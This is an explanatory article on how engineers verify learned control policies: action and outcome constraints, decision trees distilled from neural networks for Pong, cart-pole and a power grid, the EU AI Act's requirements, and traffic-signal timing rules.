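# Verifying learned control policies: what engineers can check and what end users can predict

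## What it means to verify a learned control policy

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller measures to what it does next. One of the simplest is a thermostat's, which turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Policies also control traffic signals, cooling plants, chemical processes and power grids. Engineers have traditionally written these policies by hand, from experience and textbook physics. Researchers now also obtain them by optimisation, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a computer program tries actions, measures how well they worked and adjusts its rule. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using such methods on real streets, reports that learned policies have significantly outperformed conventional signal timing in simulated traffic.

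Nobody wrote the learned rule, so nobody can vouch for it as its author. That job falls instead to the responsible engineer, who approves the controller for use and answers for its behaviour. The end user is someone the controller affects who neither designed nor approved it, such as a driver or an office worker. A proof that satisfies the engineer may be of no use to a driver waiting at a red light.

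### States, actions and rewards

A road junction can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is a list of numbers describing the junction at one moment. According to Chen and colleagues, it most often includes the number of vehicles queueing in each lane; some designs add the vehicles' positions and speeds. The *action* is the signalling decision, typically which movements get green next and for how long. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the result, such as the negative of the total queue length. The junction then moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance, and the cycle repeats. The system's *dynamics* are the law that governs these changes of state.

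The policy, usually written π, picks an action for every state: *a* = π(*s*). Learning searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total matters because a decision that looks good now can do harm later. Clearing one junction quickly may simply jam the next one. Many methods therefore estimate a quantity Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q. In any problem of realistic size a neural network does the estimating. What comes out of training is then a large table of numerical weights, from which a person can read very little.

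Two features of this procedure cause problems for anyone who has to approve the result. First, training needs far more trial and error than a real junction could tolerate, so it mostly takes place in a simulator, and no simulator matches the street exactly. Second, the algorithm optimises only the reward that the designer wrote down. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from Berkeley, points out that a policy can be optimal for the problem as specified and still miss the purpose of the system it runs. For example, if the reward counts only queues, a single car waiting on a side street barely changes it, however long the driver has been there.

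### Good averages and kept limits

Verifying a learned control policy means checking whether a stated constraint holds in every situation in a stated set. The constraints of interest here are operational, meaning limits that the system must respect in service because a law, a standard, the equipment or local practice sets them. One example is a minimum green time at a traffic light. Papers on learned control usually report averages, such as mean delay or mean energy use, but a single situation in the set that breaks the limit refutes the claim, whatever the average. The claim "this controller is safe" can't be verified because it specifies neither the constraint nor the set of situations.

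Action constraints apply only to the commands that the policy may issue. Outcome constraints, which some papers call observation constraints, apply to what instruments later measure in the system. An engineer needs to know different things before signing off on each type, as a toy example of a heater shows.

Suppose the heater adds 2 degrees per time step when the room is below 20 degrees and is otherwise off. In each step the room also loses 10% of its difference from the outdoor temperature. If T is the room temperature, O the outdoor temperature and h the heat added (2 or 0), then

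next T = T + h − 0.1 × (T − O).

Engineers can check the action constraint "never add more than 2 degrees in a step" by reading the rule's two branches. One adds 2 degrees and the other adds 0, so the rule always satisfies the constraint. This check requires no data about the weather or the walls, and its result holds for every building in every climate.

"Never fall below 18 degrees" is an outcome constraint, and the rule alone does not determine whether it holds. With 5 degrees outdoors, it holds for every room that starts at 18 or warmer. A room at 18 gains 2 degrees and loses 1.3, ending at 18.7. A room at exactly 20 gets no heat and loses 1.5, ending at 18.5. These are the lowest results with and without heating, so any room that starts at 18 or above is still at 18 or above after one step. The same argument applies to every later step.

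At −5 outdoors the same rule fails. A room that starts at 19.5 goes to 19.05, then 18.65, then 18.28, and on the fourth step to 17.95, with the heater on the whole time. If the cold persists, the room drifts towards 15 degrees, where the heat loss equals the 2 degrees the heater adds per step. No policy can hold the room at 18 when it is −5 outdoors, because that takes 2.3 degrees per step and the action constraint allows only 2. The engineer has to fit a larger heater or make a weaker claim. An average can hide this failure, since a year with 360 days at 5 degrees and five at −5 would still show a mean room temperature above 19.

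The claim should be limited to outdoor temperatures of 0 or above. A limit of −2 is too low, even though full heating at that temperature exactly balances the heat loss of a room at 18. At −1, a room at exactly 20 gets no heat, loses 2.1 degrees and drops to 17.9. A trial run from 19.5 at the same outdoor temperature would never reveal this, because that room settles towards 19.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for real buildings. The policy can guarantee the limits on its own commands, but the 24 limits on later measurements require a prediction model. The wording of a limit does not always show which kind it is. A minimum green time, for example, involves the past but is still an action constraint, and an engineer can check it on the policy alone if the policy's inputs include the time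 since the last change.

### Four ways of checking

The simplest method is inspection, in which someone reads the policy and compares it with the limit, without needing a model of the controlled system. The heater's 2-degree limit was checked this way. The policy must be short enough to read, and the reader must understand its inputs. A decision tree policy, which is a sequence of threshold tests ending in an action, can meet these conditions. So can a monotonic scoring formula, such as one in which a longer queue never lowers a lane's priority for a green light. Inspection also assumes that the equipment runs the policy as written, which is a question about software. In general, inspection can verify only constraints on actions.

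Mathematical proof can go further and does not require a readable policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies proofs by how far into the future they apply. A step-wise proof covers a single decision. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a solver determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, the region contains every sensor reading within the noise range for that situation, and the forbidden output is "forward". The calculation does not use a model of the robot's surroundings.

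Solvers do this in two ways. An exact search either finds a violating input, which is useful for debugging, or proves that none exists, but in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. The second method computes an envelope guaranteed to contain every output the network can give for that region. If the envelope doesn't overlap the forbidden outputs, the constraint holds. If it partly overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, and the solver splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Exact answers can take much longer to compute. On one aircraft benchmark in the survey, mapping the full region of inputs that lead to an unsafe action took 6,352 seconds. A faster method found about 91% of that region in 13 seconds, and one that tolerates a small error rate found about as much in 0.3 seconds.

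An outcome constraint requires what Marzari and colleagues call multi-step verification, which examines the policy and the controlled system running together as a closed loop, each affecting the other. The heater argument at 5 degrees outdoors was a small proof of this kind. Such proofs quickly become harder for a neural network and a real plant, because the bounds on the possible states tend to widen with every step until they are too loose to be useful. The survey reports that the field does not yet have standard benchmarks for them. The proofs also assume particular dynamics, so the heater proof holds only while the room's window is shut. If someone opens the window and the heat loss doubles to 20%, a room at 18 degrees falls to 17.4 in one step when it is 5 degrees outdoors.

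Simulation and live tests place fewer restrictions on the policy and require less mathematics. The engineer runs the closed loop many times and counts violations. A single violation shows that the policy can fail, while a series of runs without one supports only a statistical bound on the violation rate. If 3,000 independent runs pass without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. Statistical model checking formalizes this reasoning, and *SMC-ES* (2026) builds it into training, so that the algorithm produces a policy together with statistical guarantees, using some extra computation. The bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. For example, 3,000 runs of the heater from 19.5 degrees at −1 outdoors would all pass, but they wouldn't show how it behaves under other starting conditions. A live test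 removes the doubt about whether the simulator is accurate, but it covers only the weather and traffic that occur during the test, and it exposes people to any failures.

A run-time check blocks or replaces forbidden commands during operation, before they reach the equipment. In the buildings of Luo and colleagues, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change the learned policy's action before it reached the plant. For action constraints, such a check gives strong protection with little effort, even if the policy is opaque. However, the engineer has to trust the check and the sensors that feed it, and there has to be an acceptable command, which there is not for the heater at −5. To protect an outcome constraint, the check must also work out which commands will lead to trouble later. That again requires a model of the system or a certificate, which is a mathematical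 function that marks out safe states and the commands that keep the system among them. When a program learns the certificate from data, someone has to verify the certificate, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. Once the check starts replacing commands, the plant also runs a different controller from the one whose average performance the engineer measured.

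### The engineer who signs

These methods take time and money, and they are worth using because a named person or body answers for the outcome. Chen and colleagues argue that the jurisdictions that run traffic signals will have no confidence in learned controllers without assurances about standards such as minimum green times, and that their staff need signal plans they can audit and adjust. Gilbert and colleagues go further, proposing that designers of learning systems in safety-critical fields become something like civil engineers, with credentials certified by a public authority. They reason that the risks of reinforcement learning originate in the choice of states, actions and rewards, so someone has to examine those choices before the system runs. They want designers to record the choices in a document open to outside audit and usable in court, and they draw on tort law, where much depends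 on whether a harm was foreseeable. A written verification claim bears directly on foreseeability. An engineer who certified the heater for outdoor temperatures of 0 and above, and then approved it for a town with hard winters, could hardly argue that the cold rooms were unforeseeable.

In the European Union, part of this responsibility is now set by statute. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* (2026), the Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. The documentation must show that the system complies. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de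 Reya, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A run-time check fits this description. The duties of organisations that use high-risk systems include following the provider's instructions, ensuring competent human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary.

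These duties do not yet apply to traffic or heating controllers. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for these sectors to December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which would include many city traffic signals, must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Engineers cannot yet consult a harmonised standard to find out what evidence about a learned policy will be sufficient.

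It is also unclear which learned policies the Act will cover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost, and apply only to systems used by an operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. They include software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not software that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes electricity demand forecasting from the high-risk class when other equipment handles the core safety functions. Its only heating example is a patrol robot, which is also excluded, so the page does not clarify how a learned policy for a district heating plant would be classified.

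The guidelines date from May 2026, and the July amendment complicates them. Under the amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation are not safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are. A policy trained to save energy in a heating network could fit both descriptions in winter, when a loss of heating can endanger health. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm, so a good fallback controller may affect both the network's safety and the learned policy's legal classification.

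### What the end user needs

The Act offers the end user less. Public bodies must usually assess how high-risk AI will affect fundamental rights before using it, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes an exception for the specified critical infrastructure. The duty to inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions is hard to apply to a traffic light, which controls a stream of vehicles rather than making decisions about particular people.

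Even a generous right to information would not put the end user in the engineer's position. The engineer works before deployment, with the specification at hand, and wants a statement that covers every situation in a set. A driver wants to know whether the traffic light ahead will change in the next few seconds, and a building occupant wants to know whether the room will be warm by seven. These users see only parts of the controller's behaviour and judge it against habits formed on older equipment. They care about predictability, meaning how well a person can say in advance what the controller will do. Acceptance shows in whether people leave the automation on, comply with it and do not work around it.

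A verified constraint does not make a policy's behaviour predictable to its users. A learned heating policy could be proven to keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees all winter and still switch on and off at times that make no sense to the occupant. The toy heater at −5 is as easy to predict as a controller can be, since it stays on at every step, but the room still cools towards 15 degrees.

Engineers need to consider what end users can predict, because end users are part of the closed loop. The heater proof no longer held because someone opened a window. An occupant who distrusts the thermostat may do the same or bring in a fan heater, and a driver who has given up on a traffic light may cross on red. The system then no longer has the dynamics for which the engineer verified the policy.

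## Decision trees copied from neural networks: Pong, cart-pole and a power grid

A neural network is too large to read, and proofs about a network in closed loop soon become too loose to use. Engineers can avoid both problems by training the network and then fitting a simpler policy that imitates it. Researchers call this distillation and call the network the teacher. If the simpler policy is a decision tree, an engineer can read it and a solver can process it quickly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the best-known method, VIPER, which later work on tree policies still uses as a starting point or a baseline.

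Researchers train a network first and then copy it into a tree because reinforcement learning improves a policy by many tiny adjustments, which suit a network's weights better than a tree's yes-or-no tests. On cart-pole, a simple balancing task, Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that trains a tree directly, without a network to copy. After 200,000 practice runs, that tree scored 104 out of 200, while a three-node tree copied from a network scored 200.

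### How VIPER copies a network

The obvious way to copy a teacher, fitting a tree to recorded pairs of states and actions, tends to fail in control. When the tree makes a small mistake, it ends up in a state that the teacher would never have reached. The recorded data has no examples of what to do there, so the next mistake is likely to be worse.

VIPER takes its remedy from an earlier imitation method called DAgger. In the first round the teacher controls the system, and the algorithm records the states and actions and fits a tree to them. In the second round the tree controls the system. For every state the tree reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, the algorithm records the action the teacher would have taken. It adds these records to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them and repeats. At the end it keeps the tree that performed best in testing. For the Atari game Pong,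 Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although most of them hardly matter. VIPER gives each state *s* a weight,

w(*s*) = V(*s*) − min over *a* of Q(*s*, *a*),

where Q is the expected total reward defined earlier, here as the teacher estimates it, and V(*s*) is the Q of the teacher's own choice. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. (Some teachers produce action probabilities and no Q. For those, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead.) Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the values of up, down and stay are 10.0, 9.9 and 10.0. The weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 10, 9 and 9, which gives a weight of 1. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state turns up ten times as often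 as the first. A standard tree-fitting algorithm, CART, then builds the tree by repeatedly choosing the threshold test that best separates the teacher's actions.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. To reach a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) and DAgger's needed 7,967. To reach a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a copy's total reward can fall below the teacher's. The proof covers a more general version of the algorithm and requires a mathematical property that tree-fitting lacks, so the method is a heuristic for trees. No step of the procedure refers to a constraint. The tree stays within a limit only to the extent that the teacher did and the copy is accurate, so someone still has to check that it does.

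### Toy Pong: turning a game into a formula

The most complete of these checks is for a toy version of Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long slides along the bottom. The state consists of five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. The actions are left, right and stay. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

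"Never loses" is an outcome constraint with no time limit, and no solver can step through an endless game. Bastani and colleagues replaced it with the finite claim that a ball starting in the upper half of the box is back in the upper half within 40 steps. The slowest ball they allow moves vertically at 1 unit per step, so it can travel down and back up in that time. If the claim holds for every start in the upper half, it holds again from wherever the ball returns, and so on for ever. The heater argument at 5 degrees outdoors had the same form.

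The next step is to write the game as arithmetic. Between bounces the ball's new position is its old position plus its velocity, and a bounce reverses the sign of one velocity. The paddle moves by an amount that depends on the action, and the tree selects the action by comparing the state with thresholds. Together these cases cut the set of states into regions S₁ to Sₖ. Inside any one region, a single linear rule gives the next state. One step of the game is then the formula

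φₜ = (sₜ₋₁ ∈ S₁ and sₜ = B₁sₜ₋₁ + c₁) or … or (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sₖ and sₜ = Bₖsₜ₋₁ + cₖ),

where the B's and c's are fixed numbers, and belonging to a region is a matter of satisfying linear inequalities such as *x* ≤ 12. To test the claim, the engineer joins 40 such steps together and adds the opposite of what they hope to prove. With Y for the upper half of the box, the result is

φ₁ and … and φ₄₀ and s₀ ∈ Y and s₁ ∉ Y and … and s₄₀ ∉ Y.

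Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searches for numbers that make the whole formula true. If none exist, the claim holds for all infinitely many starting states. If such numbers exist, they describe a losing game move by move.

An engineer could put a neural network into the formula instead of the tree, but the formula would then contain one copy of the network for every time step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that this can make the problem intractable. A small tree adds only a few comparisons per step.

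VIPER's decision tree for toy Pong had 31 nodes and averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 test games, but the Z3 solver found a game it lost. When the ball started near the edge of the box, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The neural network the tree was copied from did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults elsewhere.

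They studied the losing game by hand and found a region of states in which the tree took a clearly bad action. Adding one test at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that region, fixed the problem. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9, the counterpart of the larger heater, also fixed it without changing the tree. After either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

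Bastani and colleagues could not produce this kind of proof for the real Atari game because they had no model of its dynamics, so they checked robustness, which doesn't require one. A policy is ε-robust at a state if it takes the same action at every state whose coordinates each differ by at most ε. In a tree with simple threshold tests, every leaf covers a box-shaped region, so the largest such ε can be found by measuring the distance from the state to each leaf with a different action and taking the shortest. For the 769-node tree this took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 over five randomly chosen states. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Newer tools have since replaced Reluplex, so the ratio is of historical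 interest.

Robustness is a weak guarantee. A Pong policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust but loses every point. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a limit later, because small errors compound over a long run.

### Cart-pole: one test, two leaves

In cart-pole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. In the first of their two versions, Bastani and colleagues also wanted the cart to travel to the right. The three-node tree that achieved the perfect score here has one test and two leaves. It is very easy to read, but nobody can tell from the threshold whether the pole will stay up, because that depends on masses, lengths and gravity, which don't appear in the tree.

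Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays within its limit from every starting state in which all four numbers lie within 0.05 of zero. The proof approximates the pole's nonlinear motion with linear equations, which work well at small angles. It covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step run, or 0.2 seconds at the standard simulator's 0.02 seconds per step.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens after that. They used VIPER to make 21 new trees, with size limits from 2 to 128 leaves, for the standard task, in which the cart must also stay on its track. Their verifier starts with a box containing all the starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree chooses the same action throughout each piece. For each piece, it then computes a box that is certain to contain every state that states in that piece can lead to, and repeats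 the process with the new boxes. The verifier could not prove any of the 21 trees safe for 200 steps.

For 20 of the 21 trees, König and colleagues found actual starting states from which the run failed before step 200, so overly large boxes alone can't explain that result. Three of the trees were limited to two leaves, the smallest possible size, and at least two of those failed. The verifier did pass the three best-scoring trees for the first 10 steps. One of those three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of catching it. These findings don't contradict the 2018 proof, which covered a different tree, a slightly different task and only ten steps. They show that trees can fail after the tenth step even when their average score is close to the maximum.

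König and colleagues also automated the kind of repair Bastani and colleagues did by hand for Pong. When the verifier finds a failure, their method restarts training from ten steps before it, so that the tree gets more training on situations it handles badly. They applied this to trees that were trained by a newer method, without a teacher. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no run reached 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a second task, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the same loop didn't use the failures as starting points.

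The second property Bastani and colleagues proved for cart-pole was stability, which means that from any state near upright, the system returns to upright and settles there. This is stricter than not falling. A controller can get a perfect score while the pole wobbles within its limits indefinitely, and neither the copied tree nor its neural teacher was stable. For this proof, the researchers therefore replaced the teacher with a classical controller calculated from a model of the cart. They also let each leaf contain a linear formula for the push, instead of the fixed push used in the earlier trees.

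The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system runs. Bastani and colleagues used the form V(*s*) = *s*ᵀP*s*, where P is a table of numbers, and used an optimiser to find a P and then the largest ρ for which V decreases throughout the region V(*s*) ≤ ρ. This V is unrelated to the V in VIPER's weights. A system that starts in the region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise, so it moves towards the target until it gets there. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, the optimiser took 3.9 seconds to find a region that contains every state within 0.03 of upright in all four numbers. The region lies entirely inside one leaf of the tree, so the proof is in effect about a single linear controller, of a kind that engineers could verify long before anyone distilled a network.

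### A power grid: easy to read, briefly overloaded

For a transmission grid, distillation can offer a readable controller and simulated evidence, but nobody has a five-second proof. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) provides an example of such a controller and evidence.

Every transmission line has a thermal limit, and ρ is the ratio of the line's present load to that limit. A line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. If the overload persists, the line may disconnect, which shifts its load to neighbouring lines and can start a cascade. Operators can often relieve a line without cutting power to customers by switching a line to a different busbar (a heavy conductor where lines meet) within a substation, which reroutes the current.

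Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to do this switching in a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They then made two copies of the network, using only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. One copy was a decision tree with at most 100 leaves. The other was a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees and which nobody could read through. They ran each controller on 100 scenarios not used in training, each lasting up to three weeks in five-minute steps.

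| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with teacher's first choice | Mean reward | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 1,821 | 3 of 100 |
| Teacher network | – | – | 4,530 | 37 of 100 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 of 100 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 of 100 |

The tree did as well as a forest almost a thousand times its size, and both did better than the network they imitated. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose at random among its preferred actions, while the tree and forest always take the same action in the same state. If so, some of the gain comes from removing the randomness rather than from using trees.

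The tree is also easy to follow. Its first test checks which busbar one grid element connects to. The largest leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and always selects the same rearrangement of substation 8, while most of the smaller leaves near it select a rearrangement of substation 3. An engineer could go through the 100 leaves and determine exactly which of the 219 actions the tree can select.

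In scenario 7 the tree completed all three weeks but briefly loaded one line above ρ = 1.2, more than 20% over the line's limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, and the scenario still contributed to the good average.

No one could have found the overload by reading the tree, because the tree contains no equations for how current spreads through the whole grid. The load on a line after a switching action depends on that spread, which depends on what every generator and customer is doing at that moment.

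The tree's tests add to the problem. The teacher relied mainly on line loadings, but 14 of the tree's 20 most important inputs are switch positions and only two are loadings. Two situations with identical switch positions and very different loads can therefore end in the same leaf and receive the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds similarly suggest that the tree may not distinguish small variations in the state finely enough. They also see an advantage in the switch positions, because operators think in those terms, but relying on switch positions may hide the overload.

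Dmitruka and Freivalds did no formal verification, and they describe the tree as a candidate controller without safety certification. For real use, they want filters on its actions, checks against the loss of a line and a conservative fallback. A filter could stop the overload in scenario 7 only if it had a model of the grid, which the tree lacks. The 41 scenarios that the tree did not complete matter more than the spike. In one of the scenarios they plot, all four controllers failed at about the same time, which suggests that no policy could have succeeded with the available actions.

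### How small a tree has to be

Dmitruka and Freivalds consider 199 nodes small enough to inspect directly. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, count a tree as explainable only up to 15 nodes. The two figures are compatible if they apply to different tasks. Someone checking an action constraint can take the leaves one at a time. Checking a hundred leaves by hand is tedious but feasible, and a short program can check thousands, as researchers have done for a tree that controls a building's heating and cooling. Someone who wants to understand the policy as a whole, or predict what it will do, has to keep all of it in mind. Inspecting a tree is not enough to check an outcome constraint, however small the tree is, as the three-node cart-pole tree showed.

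The tool that Kinská and colleagues built shrinks trees with a guarantee. It needs a model of the system, from which it calculates the best value V that any policy can achieve, such as the highest possible probability of reaching a goal safely. It then looks for a small tree that satisfies

|V(tree) − V| ≤ ε,

where the user chooses the tolerance ε. The tool discards states that the policy never reaches and states in which the choice makes no difference, and then it cuts branches. After cutting, a model checker recalculates the value of the tree, and if the loss exceeds ε, the tool cuts less.

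In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it sliding downhill. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Discarding irrelevant states reduces it to 21, and a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. Across 38 benchmark problems, the tool produced trees with fewer than 15 nodes in 15 cases with no tolerance and in 30 cases with a tolerance of 0.01.

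When V is the probability of staying safe, ε is an additional probability of harm. A tolerance of 0.01 allows up to one extra failure per hundred runs, on average, in exchange for a smaller tree. The hillside robot's simple route carries this kind of added risk, because the robot may slide repeatedly into an obstacle. The tool reports the added risk, so the responsible engineer can reject the tree. Even a very small tree can be impossible to predict. For 18 of the benchmarks, the tool produced a single node, meaning "always take this action", and wherever that action is unavailable, the controller picks one of the others at random.

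Without a model, engineers have to use test runs to judge how far they can cut a tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove the least-visited nodes first. After each cut they run the policy again, and they keep the cut only if the average reward holds up. On cart-pole they got down to six leaves with no loss in performance. On most tasks the reward collapsed when they cut past a certain point, and some rarely visited nodes turned out to be crucial. They measured readability by the number of leaves and left testing this measure on people to future work.

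Pruning a tree by average reward can remove branches that prevent rare failures. Suppose a branch exists only to prevent a failure that would otherwise occur in 12 of 100 million runs. Removing it would barely change the average reward, so it would be among the first candidates for pruning, and no practical number of test runs would reveal the difference. Engineers therefore have to treat the pruned tree as a new policy and repeat any proof about the old one.

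Thresholds cause a further problem that more pruning cannot solve. A network can push a little harder as a pole leans a little further, but an ordinary tree gives one fixed output per leaf. Near a threshold, a tiny change in the state flips the command, the system responds, and the command flips back. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, copied a smooth neural controller for a pole on a cart into a tree at most seven tests deep. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps, but it switched the direction of the force at high frequency where the network had acted smoothly. On real equipment such chattering wears out motors and valves. (The size of swing they report exceeds the angle at which a run is supposed to end, so only the qualitative finding is usable.)

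A limit on how often equipment may switch is the same kind of action constraint as a minimum green time. A tree cannot enforce this limit unless its inputs include the time since the last switch, so the engineer has to add that input or a run-time check. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. That would reduce wear on the motor, but a proof about the tree alone would no longer apply to the filtered output.

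### Checking the network itself

Proofs about a copied tree do not extend to the original network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures the difference for a group of cooperating agents. Its trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time, and in simulations of the original networks the verified properties held to within 0.6 percentage points. These results are useful statistical evidence about the networks, but they do not prove that the properties hold for them.

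Engineers can verify some systems without copying the network into a decision tree. The tool COOL-MC starts from the system's initial state, runs the network to get its action, and lists every state that can follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. This produces a complete model of what can happen under that policy, from which a model checker calculates exact probabilities. The method uses only the network's action in each state, so the network's internal complexity hardly matters.

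In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used the tool on a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank, where stock expires within five days. Only 5,209 of the model's 1.68 million states could occur under the policy. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 2.9%, compared with about 3 in 10 billion under the best possible policy, which could still be computed for a model of this size. Around half of the shortages occurred without the stock first dropping below five units, so staff would have had no warning. A second *COOL-MC* paper (Gross, 2026) examined a learned policy for maintaining three bridges. That policy had a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years, although 0% was achievable. The model used artificial deterioration rates, so the 3.5% figure does not apply to any real bridge.

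The method requires a probabilistic model, a list of separate actions, and a map that fits in memory. It works well for orders and repairs, which come in whole units. The angle of a pole and the load on a power line vary continuously, so an engineer would first have to round them to a limited number of values.

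## Traffic signals: formulas that engineers can read

A traffic signal switches between a few settings, and most of the legal limits on it apply to the commands themselves, so engineers should be able to check a lot by inspection. Researchers have developed a readable kind of policy for this purpose, a formula that scores each possible green based on queues and waiting times. The controller turns on the green with the highest score.

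### The rules and where engineers enforce them

Traffic engineers divide the flow through a junction into movements, such as the northbound left turn. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have green at the same time. Whatever method chooses the phases, the signal must satisfy five kinds of rule. Conflicting movements must never have green at once. Each green must last for a minimum time. A yellow must follow the green to warn drivers that the right of way is about to change, as Florida's transport department (FDOT) explains. An all-red interval must then give vehicles already in the junction time to leave before conflicting traffic starts. Pedestrians must have enough time to cross.

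In the United States, several bodies set these rules. The federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* is the national standard because federal regulations incorporate it by reference, as Maryland's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2011) explains. States publish their own editions, such as Indiana's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which prints the state's additions in blue. Under Delaware's rules, a yellow should last between 3 and 6 seconds, with the longer times reserved for faster roads. This is labelled as guidance, which leaves room for local decisions. Chen and colleagues note that the national manual leaves the yellow and all-red times to "engineering judgement", and that state policies add recommendations on these and on minimum greens. The responsible engineer therefore picks many of the numbers. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports that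 well-timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50%.

| Rule | Who sets it | Where engineers can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting greens | National manual; local engineer lists the conflicts | Permitted actions, controller software, conflict monitor |
| Minimum green | State policy and local engineer | Permitted actions, controller software |
| Yellow | National and state guidance; local engineer picks the value | Controller software |
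| All-red | State policy and local engineer | Controller software |
| Pedestrian times | State policy and local engineer | Permitted actions, controller software |

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to leave forbidden commands off the policy's list of actions. A policy that can only choose between phases cannot select two conflicting greens. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) do this for a standard American layout with eight movements and eight permitted pairs. Before each decision, their program works out which pairs the minimum greens and clearance times currently allow. The neural network scores every pair, and the program replaces the scores of the forbidden pairs with large negative numbers, a technique called masking, so the policy effectively never picks them.

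Roadside controller software can enforce the timings by inserting the yellow and all-red intervals whenever the phase changes, so the learned policy doesn't have to choose them. Chen and colleagues also describe a system that passes a learned policy's output through logical rules based on those in signal controllers.

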